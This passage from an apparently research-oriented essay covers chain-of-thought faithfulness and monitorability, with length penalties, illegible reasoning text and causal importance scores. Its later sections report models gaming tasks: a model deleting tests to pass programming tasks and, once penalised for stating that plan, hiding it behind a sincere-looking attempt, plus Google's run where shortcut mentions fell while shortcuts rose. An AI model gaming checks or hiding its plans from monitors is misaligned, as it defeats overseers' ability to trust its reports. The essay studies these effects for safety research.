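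A score can be low because the model doesn't need the trace, or because it settles on the answer early and then adds padding. If the model settles on the answer at the tenth token of a 100-token trace, only the first nine distances can be above zero, so the score can't exceed 0.09 even if those ten tokens were essential.

Another experiment by Yu and colleagues helps to separate the two. They trained other models to answer the same tasks directly, without reasoning, and compared the results with the causal importance score and a second score, which measures whether another model can work out the answer from the trace without seeing the question. On tasks where both scores ended below 0.15, the models trained without reasoning did about 5 percentage points better on average. On the other tasks, the models trained to reason did 18 points better. This test is cleaner than the one on the loan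 model because each model was tested in the format it was trained on.

The useless traces were often short. In a Llama model, traces that had shrunk to almost nothing also had low scores. On one number puzzle, the whole trace became "reasoning process here", placeholder text from the model's instructions. Useless reasoning can therefore persist without growing, unlike the idle code in most evolved programs.

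Training on answers alone can also make reasoning matter more. On a set of hard maths problems, the score rose from 0.23 to 0.51 while accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. Yu and colleagues suggest that the score rises on tasks like these because the model can't learn to solve them without better intermediate steps.

They also found two ways to raise low scores. One was to train the model on worked solutions from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. On eight tasks where the score had ended near zero, 64 examples were enough to raise the final score from about 0.05 to about 0.4, and accuracy also improved. The examples included the reasoning but not the final answers, so the model learned how to work through the tasks.

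The other was to add the causal importance score to the reward, which raised the score and left accuracy about the same. A model could in theory get the extra reward by delaying a decision it could already make, but the new traces also contained more concrete steps and calculations, which suggests the change was more than a delay.

A trace that the model doesn't need can also be a sign of cheating. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang et al., 2026) uses a similar method to catch models that exploit loopholes in their tasks. A model that has found a shortcut can earn a high reward after only a small part of its reasoning. In maths and coding tests, this method detected cheating better than language models that read the traces.

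### Strange text that may do work

Some reasoning traces contain text that looks like noise. Jose (2025) tested 14 models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* and found that three of them (R1, R1-Zero and QwQ) often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then gave clear final answers. The Claude models' reasoning was much easier to read.

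Removing this text may hurt performance. When Jose cut traces off at a threshold of legibility, accuracy fell by 53%. Illegible text was also more common on harder questions, where a model is more likely to need its reasoning.

The drop suggests that the strange passages contribute something, though part of the drop may come from shortening the reasoning. The words themselves may not matter, because each token a model writes gives it another round of computation before it answers, so even a meaningless token could help. Replacing the strange text with filler of the same length would help test this.

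The amount of illegible text may also depend on how a model is run. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the R1 experiment with the same code but on a different company's servers. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30. None of the new traces scored above 5, whereas 29.4% of the originals scored above 7. Some of R1's strange text may therefore have come from the way the original host ran the model, not from its training.

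Other odd text may result from drift. OpenAI's o3 model learned to write phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". In a comment on *The unintelligibility is ours*, Biddulph doubts that this is an efficient code, since it repeats a word, and suggests that o3's style drifted because nothing rewarded it for writing like a person. That would make the wording a neutral change, even if the model still needed to write something there.

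### Penalties on length

Long traces cost money and time, so developers often add a length penalty to the reward. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compared three such methods, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a fourth. Most have close counterparts among the size restrictions used in genetic programming:

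| Method | Effect on the reward | Counterpart for programs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | Cuts off any response above the limit, which usually makes it wrong | Fixed size limit |
| Target length | Subtracts an amount for being longer or shorter than a length given in the prompt | Length penalty with a target |
| Group comparison | Gives correct responses more if they are shorter than other attempts at the same question | Length penalty |
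| Conditional penalty | Penalises long responses only if every attempt at the question is correct | Tie-breaking by length |

Suppose four correct responses have 200, 400, 600 and 1,000 tokens. The conditional penalty applies only to responses longer than the median, which is 500 tokens. It rises linearly from 0 at the median to 1 at the longest response, so it is 0.2 for the third response and 1 for the fourth. If any of the four were wrong, the penalty would be 0 for all of them.

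A length penalty can remove useless text, but it also applies to useful text. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) reports that early in training, shorter responses are often more likely to be correct, so some text can be cut. As training with the penalty continues, this relationship weakens and the penalty starts to interfere with accuracy. Stronger penalties lost more accuracy for the same reduction in length. Poli and McPhee's method for evolved programs avoids a similar problem by recalculating the penalty as the link between length and fitness changes.

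Text that looks redundant can be necessary. In *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, a model had to count the spelling mistakes in a text of about 2,500 tokens. The original model recited each word and was right 94% of the time. After training on maths problems with a length penalty, its accuracy fell to 84%. In half of its wrong answers, it had checked whole paragraphs at once and missed the single mistake. When the prompt told it to think step by step, it went back to checking each word.

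#### Whether shorter reasoning hides more

A more serious objection is that length penalties could hide a model's reasoning. Biddulph expects a penalty would probably remove vestigial text, but advises against one because it would encourage models to pack hidden meaning into fewer tokens. The loan model might also stop writing anything, whereas its vestigial text at least gives some information, though unreliable, about how it used to reason.

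Experimental results so far are mixed. Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained three models with the first three methods in the table, at several strengths, and tested them in two ways. The first test measured how much a trace helps another model predict what the trained model will decide in similar cases. For example, if 80% of predictions are right without the trace and 86% are right with it, the trace provides 30% of the possible improvement. This share fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. In one model it fell from 38.4% to about 21% when the traces became 70% shorter.

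Most of that loss came from the trained models becoming less consistent, not from missing text. They gave different answers when asked the same question again, and no explanation can fully predict such answers. In another model, traces became 65% shorter and the figure rose slightly, from 29.8% to 33.1%. Much of the original text was therefore unnecessary for predicting that model's decisions.

The second test measured whether a monitor reading the trace can detect improper influences on the answer. When the influence was the user's own opinions, detection hardly changed, even when traces were up to 70% shorter. Detection fell more on medical questions that included a misleading hint, such as a statement that most colleagues favour a particular wrong answer. Most settings reduced it only slightly, but the tightest length target reduced it substantially in all three models. In one of them,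 the monitor classified the trace as ignoring the hint in 40% of responses that followed the hint, up from 6% before training.

*Side effects of length penalty in RL* reports, by contrast, that the more the penalty shortened the traces, the more often the models openly gave a hint as a reason for their answer. Daman Arora and Andrea Zanette had earlier found that length penalties reduced such openness, but their keyword search also counted traces that mentioned the hint and then dismissed it. When the later study rescored their models and counted only traces that relied on the hint, openness increased.

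These results suggest that moderate penalties often remove text that is unnecessary for monitoring, but extreme ones can remove evidence that a monitor needs. They are weaker evidence about deliberate concealment, since none of these penalties rewarded the models for hiding anything in particular. Models can also satisfy a penalty in unexpected ways. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite an experiment in which models got around a word limit by reasoning in Chinese, presumably because written Chinese has no spaces between words.

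Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. But the smaller model used more computing overall.

### Google's accidental penalty

Penalising the content of a reasoning trace is riskier than penalising its length. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The accompanying safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), gives more detail in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model.

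| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Use of words related to shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who read only the traces would have thought the model was improving. If the features in the second row rise in proportion to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start (11 silent), there were 126 at the end (46 silent). In a comparable run where the reasoning no longer affected the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions, although it comes from a single pair of runs. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

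OpenAI had seen a similar effect in an earlier experiment, where a model could pass programming tasks by deleting the tests. Without a penalty on its reasoning, the model briefly stated its plan and deleted the tests. When training penalised it for mentioning the plan, it wrote a long, apparently sincere attempt to solve the problem, then deleted the tests anyway. Biddulph speculates that the long attempt was left over from an earlier stage of training, when the model still tried to solve the problem. If so, the attempt was useless text that remained after the penalty had hidden the model's actual plan.

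A penalty on the reasoning trace can stop a shortcut only if the model has to write down its plan to carry it out. Otherwise, training can remove the plan from the trace and leave the behaviour unchanged. Measuring how much a model depends on its trace would therefore help developers judge how much evidence a clean trace provides.
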